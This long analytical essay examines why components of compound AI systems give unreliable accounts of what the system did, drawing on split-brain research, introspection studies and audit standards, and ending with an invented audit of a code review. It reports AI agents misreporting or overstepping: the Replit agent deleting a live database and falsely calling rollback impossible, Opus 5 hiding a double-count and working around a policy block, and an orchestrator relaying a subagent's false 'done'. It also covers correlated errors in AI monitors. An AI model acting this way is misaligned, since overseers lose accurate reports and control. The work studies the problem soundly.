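A combination of models produced the middle score, although it appears under one model's name. If a user asked the system at the end of one of those mixed runs whether it did all the work itself, Opus 4.8 could name itself correctly and still take credit for steps that Fable 5 completed.

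### Changes inside the speaker

At launch, Anthropic also announced a safeguard against using Fable 5 to develop competing frontier models. Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* preserves the original wording, under which the safeguard would "not be visible to the user" and would not hand the request to another model. Instead, Anthropic would limit the quality of Fable 5's help by changing the prompt, adding a steering vector (a set of numbers that shifts the model's internal activations in a chosen direction), or applying a small trained adjustment to the weights. Anthropic estimated this would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

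Researchers and developers objected within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that critics called the hidden safeguard "secret sabotage", and that Anthropic apologised and promised to make it visible. Flagged requests would now go to Opus 4.8, with a notice. Anthropic explained, as Willison also recorded, that because people can probe a visible safeguard to find its limits, an invisible one can be narrower and interrupt fewer innocent requests, but it concluded that it had made the wrong trade-off.

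Goldman describes the original plan as Fable quietly downgrading its own responses, but under the announced design other components would have done the downgrading. If a user had asked, "Is this your best answer?", Fable 5 might have said yes with no sign in its context that this was false. If the harness had changed the prompt, the model would have received only the changed version, and if the harness had added a steering vector, the model would have had to detect a disturbance in its own processing to notice the change.

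Some disturbances have visible effects. Anthropic reports that early prototypes of the safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures and apparent distress in Mythos 5, although the launched version did not increase signs of distress. When Anthropic wanted Mythos 5's opinion of the safeguard, it gave the model internal documents about it, from which an engineer who had never run the model could have learned the same facts.

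### A true report about the model can be false of the system

A model that knew itself perfectly would still not be able to describe the system around it. The clearest evidence is in the system card for Claude Opus 5, a model released in July 2026 that also falls back to Opus 4.8 for some requests.

In Anthropic's automated audit of its models, one model probes another in simulated situations and a third scores the results. The company audited Opus 5 alone and then ran about 1,000 investigations on the full system, with its classifiers and fallback. The full system scored slightly worse on several measures, including "disallowed cyberoffense", or willingness to help with prohibited hacking, though it still did better on that measure than previously released models.

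Opus 5 is better aligned than Opus 4.8 on almost every measure in the audit, so when a classifier hands a dangerous request from Opus 5 to Opus 4.8, the request goes to a model that is somewhat more willing to help. Anthropic still considers the full system safer, because Opus 4.8 is less capable and its help is less useful to an attacker. The audit scores mostly measure willingness to help, not how much harm the help could do.

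Suppose a user asks Opus 5 how often it would help with a prohibited attack, and Opus 5 gives the correct rate for itself. The product the user is talking to would help more often than that. The actor and critic under the third view had the same problem, since each could describe its own aim correctly and miss what the pair did together.

### The Replit agent and the deleted database

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing Replit, a platform where an AI agent builds software. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted a live database during a freeze on changes. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and more than 1,190 companies. The agent then told Lemkin that rollback, which returns a project to an earlier state, would not work in this case.

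Lemkin at first believed the agent. In a post that the AI Incident Database reproduces, he wrote that it had called a rollback impossible and claimed to have destroyed every version of the database. He added, "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work." By then, Analytics India Magazine had reported as fact that the deletion was irreversible, and had written that the AI's own logs confirmed this. The logs can't have established that, since Lemkin got the data back.

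The agent's account mixed several kinds of claim. It admitted running commands without permission, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that it had deleted production data. It also said it had "panicked" on seeing empty results, a claim about its reasons that outsiders could not easily check. Its false claim was about rollback, which was part of the surrounding platform. The agent stated that claim as confidently as the one about the deletion, although being right about the deletion did not make it an authority on recovery.

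Replit's description might not have settled whether rollback could restore Lemkin's data. According to a passage quoted by The Stack, rollback covers "any database changes" but affects the "development environment", and Lemkin had lost production data. Someone had to try the rollback to find out. Lemkin later told Fortune that, knowing what he now did about AI, he would have challenged the agent instead of relying on it.

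### Grok's explanations of its suspension

On 11 August 2025 the social network X briefly suspended the account of Grok, a chatbot made by its sister company xAI. When the account returned, users asked Grok what had happened, and it gave several explanations, according to the news agency AFP. It told some users that X had suspended it for accusing Israel and the United States of genocide in Gaza. In other replies it blamed a technical bug, X's rules on hateful conduct, or users who had reported its answers as wrong.

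Elon Musk, who controlled both companies, wrote that the suspension was "just a dumb error" and that Grok didn't know the reason. But NBC News had already published an article whose headline mentioned the chatbot's "political explanations" for going offline. Benj Edwards criticised this coverage in *Why it's a mistake to ask chatbots about their mistakes* (2025), an article for Ars Technica. He argued that asking a chatbot to explain its mistakes assumes a consistent individual with knowledge of itself, when the answer comes from a text generator that may have no information about the other layers of the product.

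The explanations don't strictly contradict one another. A faulty filter could have mistaken a post about Gaza for hateful conduct, for example. Musk also had an interest in making the suspension look like an accident, so his word doesn't prove that the political explanation was false. The stronger reason to doubt Grok is that X's moderation system, not the chatbot, suspended the account, and no public evidence shows that the system sent Grok the reason for the suspension. Grok could search posts on X, so it may have repeated users' guesses. Those users could then have taken its answer as confirmation from a source with inside knowledge.

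### The chicken claw and the snow scene

The split-brain patients in Korsgaard's argument are a human example of a speaking part that lacks information about what another part did. Surgeons had cut the corpus callosum, the nerves joining the two halves of their brains, to treat severe epilepsy. In most people, the left hemisphere controls speech. It also receives what the eyes see to the right of where they are looking and controls most fine movement of the right hand. The right hemisphere does the same for the left side of view and the left hand.

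Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux described the best-known experiment in *The Integrated Mind* (1978). Their patient, whom they called P.S., looked at a point in the middle of a screen. The experiment then went as follows:

1. The researchers briefly showed a chicken's claw on the right of the screen and a snow scene on the left. P.S.'s left hemisphere received the claw and his right hemisphere received the snow.
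2. P.S. chose matching pictures from a set that both hemispheres could see. His right hand pointed to a chicken and his left hand to a shovel.
3. The researchers asked him why he had chosen those pictures.
4. He answered that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

The left hemisphere produced that answer. It had received the picture of the claw and could see the left hand pointing to a shovel, but had no information about the snow. The answer was a sensible guess, but P.S. gave it as a plain statement of his reason. Psychologists call this confabulation, which is giving a false account without intending to deceive. In another test, the researchers showed the word "walk" to a patient's right hemisphere. He stood up, and when they asked why, he said he was going to get a Coke.

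Gazzaniga called the process behind such answers the interpreter. On his account, the left hemisphere constantly looks for explanations of what the person does, including actions that it didn't start. A stranger who had seen only the claw and the two chosen pictures could also have explained the shovel by mentioning the chicken shed, so P.S.'s speaking hemisphere fails the test of special access for that choice.

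P.S. also shows what an investigator can miss by listening only to the speaker. His right hemisphere couldn't talk, but it understood some language and could spell with the left hand. P.S. said he wanted to be a draughtsman when he was asked aloud what job he wanted. When the researchers put the question to his right hemisphere, his left hand spelled out "automobile race".

### How divided the patients are

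Researchers disagree about how far these results extend. Pinto and colleagues (2017), in *Split brain: divided perception but undivided consciousness*, tested two patients whose surgeons had cut the whole corpus callosum. Both patients could report where objects appeared anywhere on a screen, by speaking or with either hand. On the standard account, they should have been unable to say what appeared on the left or point to it with the right hand. But they couldn't compare an object on one side with an object on the other. Pinto and colleagues concluded that the surgery had divided the patients' perception without creating two conscious agents.

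Volz, Gazzaniga and colleagues replied in 2018 that the results don't require a single consciousness. Each hemisphere has some control over the arm on its own side, and the halves can cue each other through small movements, as Korsgaard noted. The patients could also have become good at this cueing over years of living with divided brains. The philosopher Elizabeth Schechter takes a middle position in *Self-Consciousness and "Split" Brains* (2018), arguing that such a patient has two minds but is one person.

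The chicken-shed example holds whether the patient has one mind or two. Both sides of that debate accept that some information doesn't cross between the hemispheres, and an explanation made without that information can be wrong.

### Where the parallel fails

An orchestrator that explains C's early stop by guessing that "the other seven files looked like duplicates" resembles P.S. explaining the shovel. But a designer can usually remedy this by letting the orchestrator read C's transcript, which the harness stores. P.S.'s left hemisphere could learn what the right one had seen only if someone told him.

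A split-brain patient's hemispheres share a body, a blood supply and many years of life as a connected brain. A router and the model it selects may share nothing except the request, so a compound system can be more divided than any such patient. It is also less stable, because a conversation with Fable 5 can continue under Opus 4.8, whereas P.S. had the same left hemisphere throughout the interview.

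Confabulation is also easier to discourage in software than in someone like P.S., who gave his explanation without hesitation. A developer can train a model to answer "I have no record of why C stopped", or have the harness reject any explanation that doesn't cite a trace entry.

### What a model can detect in itself

The comparison with P.S. assumes that the speaker at least has access to its own states. Language models seem to have real but narrow and unreliable access to theirs.

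Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of internal features estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit, and the model combined the two to get 95. When asked how it had done this, the model described the method taught in schools, adding the 6 and the 9 and carrying the 1. People explain addition this way in the texts a model learns from, and someone who could not see inside the model would have guessed the same.

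Jack Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for better access using concept injection. Lindsey recorded a model's activations on text with a particular feature, such as capital letters, and subtracted its activations on ordinary text to get a vector for that concept. He then added the vector to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. Anthropic had planned to use the same basic technique, in the form of steering vectors, on Fable 5.

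Claude Opus 4.1, one of the best performers, sometimes reported an injected thought and named it correctly before it had written anything that could reveal the concept, so it could not have got the answer by reading its own output. This happened only about 20% of the time, even at the best injection strength and the best point in the network. The model usually missed weak injections, and very strong ones made its answers incoherent.

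In another test, Lindsey put an out-of-place word such as "bread" into the model's reply and then asked whether it had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into its activations from before the word appeared, the model more often accepted the word as intended, and sometimes made up a reason for it. Its answer apparently depended on its earlier activations, so changing them could make the answer false. A model that takes over a conversation has even less to go on, because its activations played no part in writing the earlier replies.

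Later work found the ability fragile. In *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source*, Hahami, Jain and Sinha (2025) matched the 20% rate with a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, but the model's performance collapsed when they changed the wording or offered multiple-choice answers. The model was better at judging how strong an injection was.

An earlier study by Binder, Chua and colleagues, *Looking Inward* (2024), tested whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can. They trained Llama 70B to predict simple features of its own answers to hypothetical prompts, and trained GPT-4o to predict the same features from the same record of Llama's behaviour. Llama predicted itself better, although GPT-4o was the stronger model. The advantage disappeared on more complex tasks.

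| What the model had to do | Model | Success rate | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice and name an injected concept | Claude Opus 4.1 | About 20% | No false alarms in 100 runs without an injection |
| Notice and name an injected concept | Llama 3.1 8B | 20% | Collapsed with different questions |
| Judge an injection's strength on a four-step scale | Llama 3.1 8B | Up to 70% | 25% by chance |
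| Predict its own answers | Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% for GPT-4o |

All these models are at least a year old, and newer ones may do better, but the system card for Opus 5 gives some reason for caution. Anthropic used a tool that translates internal activations into short descriptions and compared these with the model's visible reasoning. While auditing expenses in one task, Opus 5 found that two rules would count the same receipt twice. It wrote that it would include both charges and note the overlap. At the same point, the tool's descriptions included "maybe the grader is lenient", although nothing in the task mentioned a grader. The final report gave the double-counted total without the note.

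In another case, a policy block stopped Opus 5 from deleting rows in a production table, and it used a workaround without asking. The descriptions suggested that it was acting as though the user had already approved, but the user had not. Anthropic took these examples mostly from an early version of the model and from runs that its monitors had flagged, so they don't show how common such gaps are. The tool is also a model, and its descriptions could be wrong. Opus 5 often says in interviews that it can't introspect reliably.

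### Why access to oneself does not extend to a subagent

Lindsey counts a self-report as introspective only if it is accurate and depends on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report. The state must also influence the report internally, so a report doesn't count if the model learned about its state by reading its own earlier output.

An orchestrator's statement about C fails the last condition by design. C's activations exist only in the computation that runs C. They can influence the orchestrator only through the text C returns, and anyone else with that text can draw the same conclusions. For the same reason, relaying a claim through the orchestrator does not make it more reliable.

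Giving both components the same weights doesn't change this. Two instances of one model are like two people with the same education and temperament, who might guess each other's choices well but can't feel each other's pain. The results from *Looking Inward* suggest these guesses could be quite good. If a model can predict itself better than another model can, it can probably predict a copy of itself better too, as long as it has the copy's instructions. An orchestrator that shares C's weights might therefore predict how C would usually handle 13 files better than a different model could.

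But predicting what C usually does is different from reporting what C did. Instances with the same weights and the same task can act differently, because models generate text partly at random. In the browser tests described under the fourth view, one model reported an interrupted login in most runs but not all, and no one could have identified the exceptions from its habits alone. The prediction may also be biased if the orchestrator expects its copy to be thorough and C is not.

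A fork comes closer, because it begins with a copy of the orchestrator's conversation. The two instances share the same information up to the split, but neither has any information about what the other does afterwards. *Cache-to-Cache* (2025), by Fu and colleagues, describes a more direct connection that passes part of one model's internal state to another in place of text. An orchestrator linked to C in this way might receive information that C never put into words. It would still have to interpret that information correctly, which models often fail to do even with their own states.

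The orchestrator can't get C's access by reading C's transcript either. In the orchestrator's context, the transcript is a document about another agent, and it produces different activations from the ones C had. Recreating C's activations would require running the same model on exactly C's context, including its hidden reasoning, which Anthropic lets developers pass back to the same model even though they can't read it. That amounts to restarting C. The client could then ask C why it stopped after six files, and C would be better placed to answer than any other component. But C may still describe its own reasons no better than Claude 3.5 Haiku described its arithmetic.

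## How auditors weigh conflicting statements from several components

Restarting C and asking why it stopped would add one more statement to several that already conflict. The third question on which the four views differ is how to weigh such evidence.

Financial auditors have long worked on a similar problem, because much of their evidence about a company comes from the people who run it. Three of their rules partly apply to compound AI systems.

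### Statements from the people in charge

Near the end of an audit, a company's managers sign a letter confirming certain matters to the auditor, such as that they have recorded every transaction. Auditors call these confirmations written representations, and ISA 580 is the international standard for them. The Irish version, IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 580* (2022), treats them as necessary evidence, like managers' answers to the auditor's questions, but not as sufficient on their own for any matter they cover. The British version, from the Financial Reporting Council, which regulates auditors, adds that a reliable letter doesn't change how much other evidence the auditor needs. If the managers confirm in writing that a warehouse holds 10,000 chairs, the auditor still has to check the stock.

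The letter is necessary because, according to Chartered Accountants Ireland's *Auditing and Assurance Standards and Guidance*, an auditor can't judge from other evidence alone whether managers have met their basic responsibilities, which include giving the auditor all the relevant information. If the managers won't confirm that they have, or the auditor finds their confirmation unreliable, the auditor has to disclaim (decline to give) an opinion on the accounts, even if every document the auditor examined was in order.

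ISA 580 also requires auditors to investigate when managers' written statements contradict other evidence. If the conflict remains, the auditors reconsider the managers' competence and integrity, and how far to rely on their other statements.

An auditor of a compound system should likewise obtain the orchestrator's statement but never accept it as the only evidence of what the system did. If one of the orchestrator's claims is proven wrong, the auditor should also trust the others less. For example, if it was wrong about C's files, the auditor should recheck its claim that A found no security holes.

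A person at the vendor has to confirm that the auditor has every component's log. The auditor can't tell from a trace alone whether it is complete, and an orchestrator that receives only summaries can't check the full logs.

The comparison is weaker for the orchestrator itself because, unlike a manager, it has nothing to lose by signing a false letter. A manager was also at the company during the year, whereas an orchestrator questioned after a run relies on stored text and may answer differently from one restart to the next. The orchestrator's original report is still essential evidence of what the client was told.

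### Conclusions that rest on other people's work

The auditor of a multinational company usually can't examine every subsidiary, so other auditors, called component auditors, do some of the work locally. ICAEW's *The changing nature of group audits*, a guide from a professional body for accountants, explains that the partner leading the group audit is responsible for the quality of the component auditors' work. IAASB's *ISA 600 (Revised)*, the international standard on group audits, bars the lead auditor from mentioning a component auditor in the final report unless the law requires it, so the lead auditor can't use the report to shift blame for a wrong opinion.

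The lead auditor also decides what the components are. The definition quoted in Audit Assistant's *New Audit Standard for Groups* allows a component to be an entity, business unit, function, activity or a combination of these. ICAEW's *Group auditing nine key changes for auditors* gives the example of a shared service centre that has no separate legal existence. An auditor of a compound AI system needs the same freedom, because a router or summarising model may affect an answer without appearing in a diagram of "the agents".

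Small errors in several components can add up to a large one, which auditors call aggregation risk. Suppose the client accepts a review that misses at most three of the 40 files. If the orchestrator allowed each of its three subagents to miss three, the system could miss nine. ISA 600 therefore requires a lower threshold for each component than for the group.

Applied to AI, this rule requires whoever issues the system's report to be able to support every claim in it, including claims from subagents, so the issuer needs access to the subagents' work. IAASB's *ISA 600 Group Audits Factsheet* lists obstacles for group auditors, such as restricted access to people, information or a component auditor's files, and notes that the revised standard includes guidance on overcoming them. An orchestrator that can read only C's final message has similarly restricted access, but its designers created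 that restriction and can remove it.

However, component auditors check work that other people did, while C did the work it reported on. Its "done" is therefore closer to a subsidiary manager's statement than to an auditor's finding. The monitor is more like a component auditor, provided that it examined C's work and didn't just read C's message. In a system with no such check, the orchestrator has no audit work to rely on, however many subagents report to it.

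### Subcontractors inside and outside the report

Companies that run payroll or store data for others often hire an auditor to report on their controls, the procedures that prevent or catch errors. Customers can then rely on one report instead of each sending an inspector. Reporting is harder when the company uses a subcontractor, such as a cloud host. *How subservice organizations are presented in SOC reports*, by the accounting firm Schneider Downs, describes two ways to handle this. The inclusive method covers the subcontractor's relevant controls, and the carve-out method excludes them.

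Under *ISAE 3402, Assurance Reports on Controls at a Service Organization* (2022), published by MIA, the Malaysian accountants' institute, a company that uses a carve-out must still include in its description the nature of the subcontractor's services and its own controls for monitoring the subcontractor. According to Compass IT Compliance's *Subservice Organizations in SOC Reports*, carve-outs are the usual choice because the inclusive method requires the subcontractor to give the auditor access and is harder to organise.

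An AI system's report could follow the same convention. For each component, it would either cover the work or name the component and say that its work is excluded. "Three subagents reviewed the files, and I have not checked their work" is a carve-out. "All 40 files were reviewed" reads like an inclusive report, although the orchestrator had only enough evidence for a carve-out.

Disclosing what a report leaves out helps less with a compound AI system than in business. A customer who learns that a report leaves out a cloud host can often ask for the host's own audit report, but there is no such report on C. The client would need the trace, or a vendor willing to examine it. Service reports also describe fairly stable arrangements, whereas a compound system can send consecutive requests to different models, so a list of what the report covers may be accurate for only one run.

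### Why repetition is not corroboration

Suppose a component says "done" in 90% of cases when its work is complete and in 10% when it isn't. Before it reports, the auditor considers complete and incomplete work equally likely, so the odds are 1 to 1. Bayes' rule gives the odds after the report:

new odds = old odds × P("done" | complete) / P("done" | incomplete)

The fraction is 0.9/0.1, or 9. The new odds are 9 to 1, which is a probability of 90%.

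If a second component with the same error rates examines the work itself and also reports "done", and its errors are independent of the first component's, the auditor multiplies the odds by 9 again. The odds become 81 to 1, a probability of 81/82, or about 98.8%.

If the orchestrator instead relays "done" whenever C says it, the second message is certain once C has spoken, whether or not the work is complete. The fraction for that message is 1/1, so the probability stays at 90%, even after ten more relays.

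In many real cases, the second component sometimes copies the first and sometimes checks independently. If it copies with probability r, the probability that both report "done" is 0.9 × (r + 0.9(1 − r)) when the work is complete and 0.1 × (r + 0.1(1 − r)) when it isn't.

| How often the second component copies the first | Probability that the work is complete after two reports of "done" |
|---|---|
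| Never | 98.8% |
| 10% of the time | 97.7% |
| Half the time | 94.0% |
| Always | 90.0% |

Reports on different pieces of work don't corroborate each other. Suppose A, B and C each report "done" for their own part of a 40-file review, and each part is 90% likely to be complete. If the parts are independent, the probability that the whole review is complete is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. The orchestrator has only one report on each part, and adding more parts would lower the figure further.

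The 90% and 10% figures also assume more reliable reporting than OverclaimBench found, where about 80% of the reports on incomplete reviews failed to disclose the gap. If a component never mentions a gap after a complete review and fails to mention one after 80% of incomplete reviews, a report that mentions no gap raises the probability that the review was complete from 50% to only about 56%.

### Monitors built on the same model

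The calculation requires independent evidence, and whether a monitor provides it depends on how the monitor reaches its verdict. A monitor that reads only C's "done" and passes it as satisfactory is just repeating C's claim. A monitor that reads C's transcript has better evidence, but if it runs on the same model as C, it may make the same mistakes in interpreting that transcript.

Reid and colleagues describe two ways that agents can fail together. In "monoculture collapse", agents built on similar models fail on the same inputs. In "conformity bias", agents reinforce one another's errors instead of judging independently, which gives a false impression of consensus. Conformity bias can affect even agents built on different models if they see one another's answers before giving their own.

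Measurements support the concern about similar models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by Elliot Kim and colleagues, compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random among three wrong options. Sharing a developer or an architecture made errors more alike, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they shared neither. Buying the monitor from a different company therefore helps less than one might expect.

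Models acting as judges also tend to give higher scores to models similar to themselves. Goel and colleagues found this in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), where they measured how far models' mistakes overlapped. They also found that mistakes were becoming more alike as models became more capable. The 2026 tests by Mao and colleagues suggest that orchestrators have a similar bias towards subagents labelled as their own family.

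Neither 2025 study tested monitors watching agents at work, and newer models may behave differently. Even so, the results make it unsafe to count a monitor's approval as a second independent report. The 60% figure does not determine r, but if a monitor repeated C's error half the time, its approval would raise the probability from 90% to 94% rather than 98.8%.

In the model above, copying can produce only agreement, so the monitor can disagree with C only when it has checked independently. If C reports "done" and the monitor reports "not done", the two reports cancel and the probability returns to 50% for any r below 1. A flag from a monitor that shares C's model therefore deserves as much attention as a flag from any other monitor with the same error rates, even though its approval deserves less.

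Changing the evidence can help more than changing the model. A short program that counts file reads can detect unread files that a different model would miss if it read only C's summary. Cyber Sierra, a company whose work appears in IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), combined both kinds of check in a system that answers security questionnaires. A model judged whether each answer matched the retrieved evidence, and separate metrics scored the answer's relevance and faithfulness. If an answer didn't pass both checks within three attempts, the software stopped the run.

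Cyber Sierra also found that its agent made errors when it drew on expired documents. A judge comparing such an answer with the same expired document might well have approved it. The company added versions and expiry dates to the source material so that ordinary rules could select current documents before the agent used them.

### Auditing the 40-file review

In the invented case, an auditor could begin by using the configuration and run settings to list the components, because the orchestrator may not have information about all of them. The list includes the orchestrator, the three subagents, the monitor, the harness and the file server. The auditor also checks whether a fallback model took over at any point, and in this case none did.

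Next the auditor sorts the claims by type. "All 40 files were reviewed" is partly a claim about actions, which the auditor can check against the trace. It also implies that the review was competent, which requires different evidence. C's "done" could mean that C read 13 files or only that it had stopped, so the auditor records both readings. If anyone has claimed that C stopped because the files were duplicates, the auditor puts that on a separate list of reasons, and puts the aim of a complete review on a list of goals.

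The auditor then collects each component's statement separately, starting with the original messages. The auditor puts any new questions to restarted copies and labels these as new runs, because their answers are not records of the original run. Each copy gets the same open question, "Which files did you open, and how much of each did you read?", without seeing the others' answers. A leading question such as "You did read all 13, didn't you?" would encourage a copy to say yes, and showing C the orchestrator's figure would encourage C to agree with it.

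Only after that does the auditor compare the answers with the trace. Suppose the results are these:

| Component | Original statement | Answer when questioned | What the trace contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Report on 14 files | Lists 14 files, all read in full | 14 files read in full |
| B | Report on 13 files | Lists 13 files, all read in full | 13 files read in full |
| C | "Done" | Lists six files, all read in full | Five files read in full, 200 of 940 lines of export.py |
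| Orchestrator | "All 40 files were reviewed" | Opened none, relied on three replies | No file reads, three replies received |
| Monitor | C's run was short | Applied a rule about short runs | Six reads for 13 assigned files |

C's new answer is more accurate than "done" but still wrong about export.py. It also doesn't independently confirm the six reads, because the restarted copy got them from the same stored transcript. The file server's access log is a better second source, and it also shows 33 files.

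The auditor should make two separate findings about the monitor's flag. First, the flag was correct, because C opened only six of its 13 files. The auditor can establish this without judging the monitor's general reliability. Second, the system's controls failed, because the flag went to a dashboard and nobody acted on it before the orchestrator reported to the client. That would have been a failure even if C had read every file. The absence of flags on A and B doesn't prove that their work was sound. A test run with a known gap would show whether the monitor catches gaps in longer runs.

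The auditor can now write a statement for the system:

> The system opened 33 of the 40 files and read 32 in full. It read 200 of the 940 lines of the other, export.py, and did not open the remaining seven files assigned to subagent C. These figures come from the harness's log and agree with the file server's log. The vendor has confirmed in writing that it supplied the logs of all components. The orchestrator wrongly reported a complete review, relying on C's message, "done", without checking it. A monitor flagged C's run, but nobody acted on the flag. The logs do not show why C stopped. This statement covers which files the system read, not whether it found the problems in them.

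The last sentence excludes part of the work from the audit, and a client about to release the software would probably want that part checked. A person or a second system could re-review a sample of the files, including some with planted errors, to estimate how many problems the subagents missed. The vendor can add a promise to read the remaining files by a certain date, but the auditor can't make that promise on the vendor's behalf.

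If the vendor had lost C's log and the file server kept none, the auditor could confirm only the 27 files that A and B read. For the rest, the auditor would have only C's two conflicting statements, and should report 27 confirmed files and disclaim any opinion on the other 13. Adding C's six to reach 33 would present an unsupported claim as confirmed, even though the total happens to be correct.

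### What current rules require

Singapore has the most detailed official guidance for organisations on systems with several agents, though it is not law. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) announced the framework on 22 January 2026, and the government agency IMDA published version 1.5 on 20 May.

Several of IMDA's recommendations would have helped in the 40-file case. IMDA advises organisations to log actions and interactions across all components, to protect the logs of failures from deletion, and to test agents together as well as separately. It also recommends giving each agent its own identity, tied to a supervising agent, a human user or a department, and recording the capacity in which the agent acts. Agents should also exchange structured messages instead of free text. IMDA recommends this to keep stray instructions from passing between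 agents, but a required field for "files opened" would also have kept C from replying with one word.

The framework recommends that agents monitor other agents, with some human review. It also warns that a model's written reasoning may not faithfully explain its actions. That warning applies to the framework's own case study of Dayos, an automation company that lets an agent handle simple IT requests such as password resets, which make up 60% of the company's tickets. Every two weeks, a reviewer audits a sample of the agent's "reasoning chains", which include its logic and a confidence score. As described, this audit covers only the agent's own account. By the standard of ISA 580, the reviewer would also need to check the password resets themselves.

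Under the framework, people answer for a system, and users should receive the contact details of those responsible for an agent. In another case study, PwC Singapore uses three coordinated agents to draft sections of internal reports. It divides responsibility among the owner of the use case, a risk team, the developers and the staff who review the drafts. None of the three agents has to account for what the others did.

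The European Union's AI Act sets binding duties, but the most relevant ones don't apply yet. They cover "high-risk" systems, meaning those used for the sensitive purposes listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and those in regulated products under Annex I. The Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) gives one reason for the delay, which is that the technical standards weren't ready. The first of those standards came out in October 2026.

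| Duty for high-risk systems | What it requires | What it leaves open for a compound system |
|---|---|---|
| Article 12, logging | Automatic recording of events throughout the system's life | Whether the log must identify the component that acted and whose instructions it followed |
| Article 19, keeping logs | The provider keeps logs under its control for at least six months | Logs that a supplier controls |
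| Article 25(4), suppliers | A written agreement on the information, access and help that suppliers give the provider | Makers of free and open-source tools, whom it exempts |

Article 12 of the EU AI Act, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, requires logs that help people identify risks and monitor the system, but it specifies minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are not enough when people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles and faulty delegation. The same criticism applies to delegation between models, since a log could record every file C opened without showing how many the orchestrator had told it to open.

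The retention duty (activeMind.legal, *Article 19*) covers only logs under the provider's control. If C runs on another company's servers, its transcript may fall outside that duty. The provider could secure access through the written agreement required by *Article 25* (AI Act Service Desk), which now expressly covers suppliers of AI models. But the exemption for free and open-source tools could cover the harness, which often writes the log. The provider would then have to ensure on its own that the harness records enough. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from the European think tank CERRE, notes that real supply chains are often more complex and changeable than the roles defined in the Act.

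None of these provisions specifies which component must give the system's account, or requires a developer to appoint one. The nearest rule, *Article 86* (activeMind.legal), applies to the deployer, the person or organisation using the system. Someone significantly affected by a decision based on the output of most Annex III systems can demand that the deployer explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. Rule 30(b)(6) similarly makes a company answer through a witness it has prepared. Article 86 doesn't specify whether the deployer should rely on the orchestrator, a subagent or the log.

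A code review like the one in the example would probably not count as high-risk, so the client would have to require the vendor by contract to name a person who will sign the account and to keep the logs that person will need.
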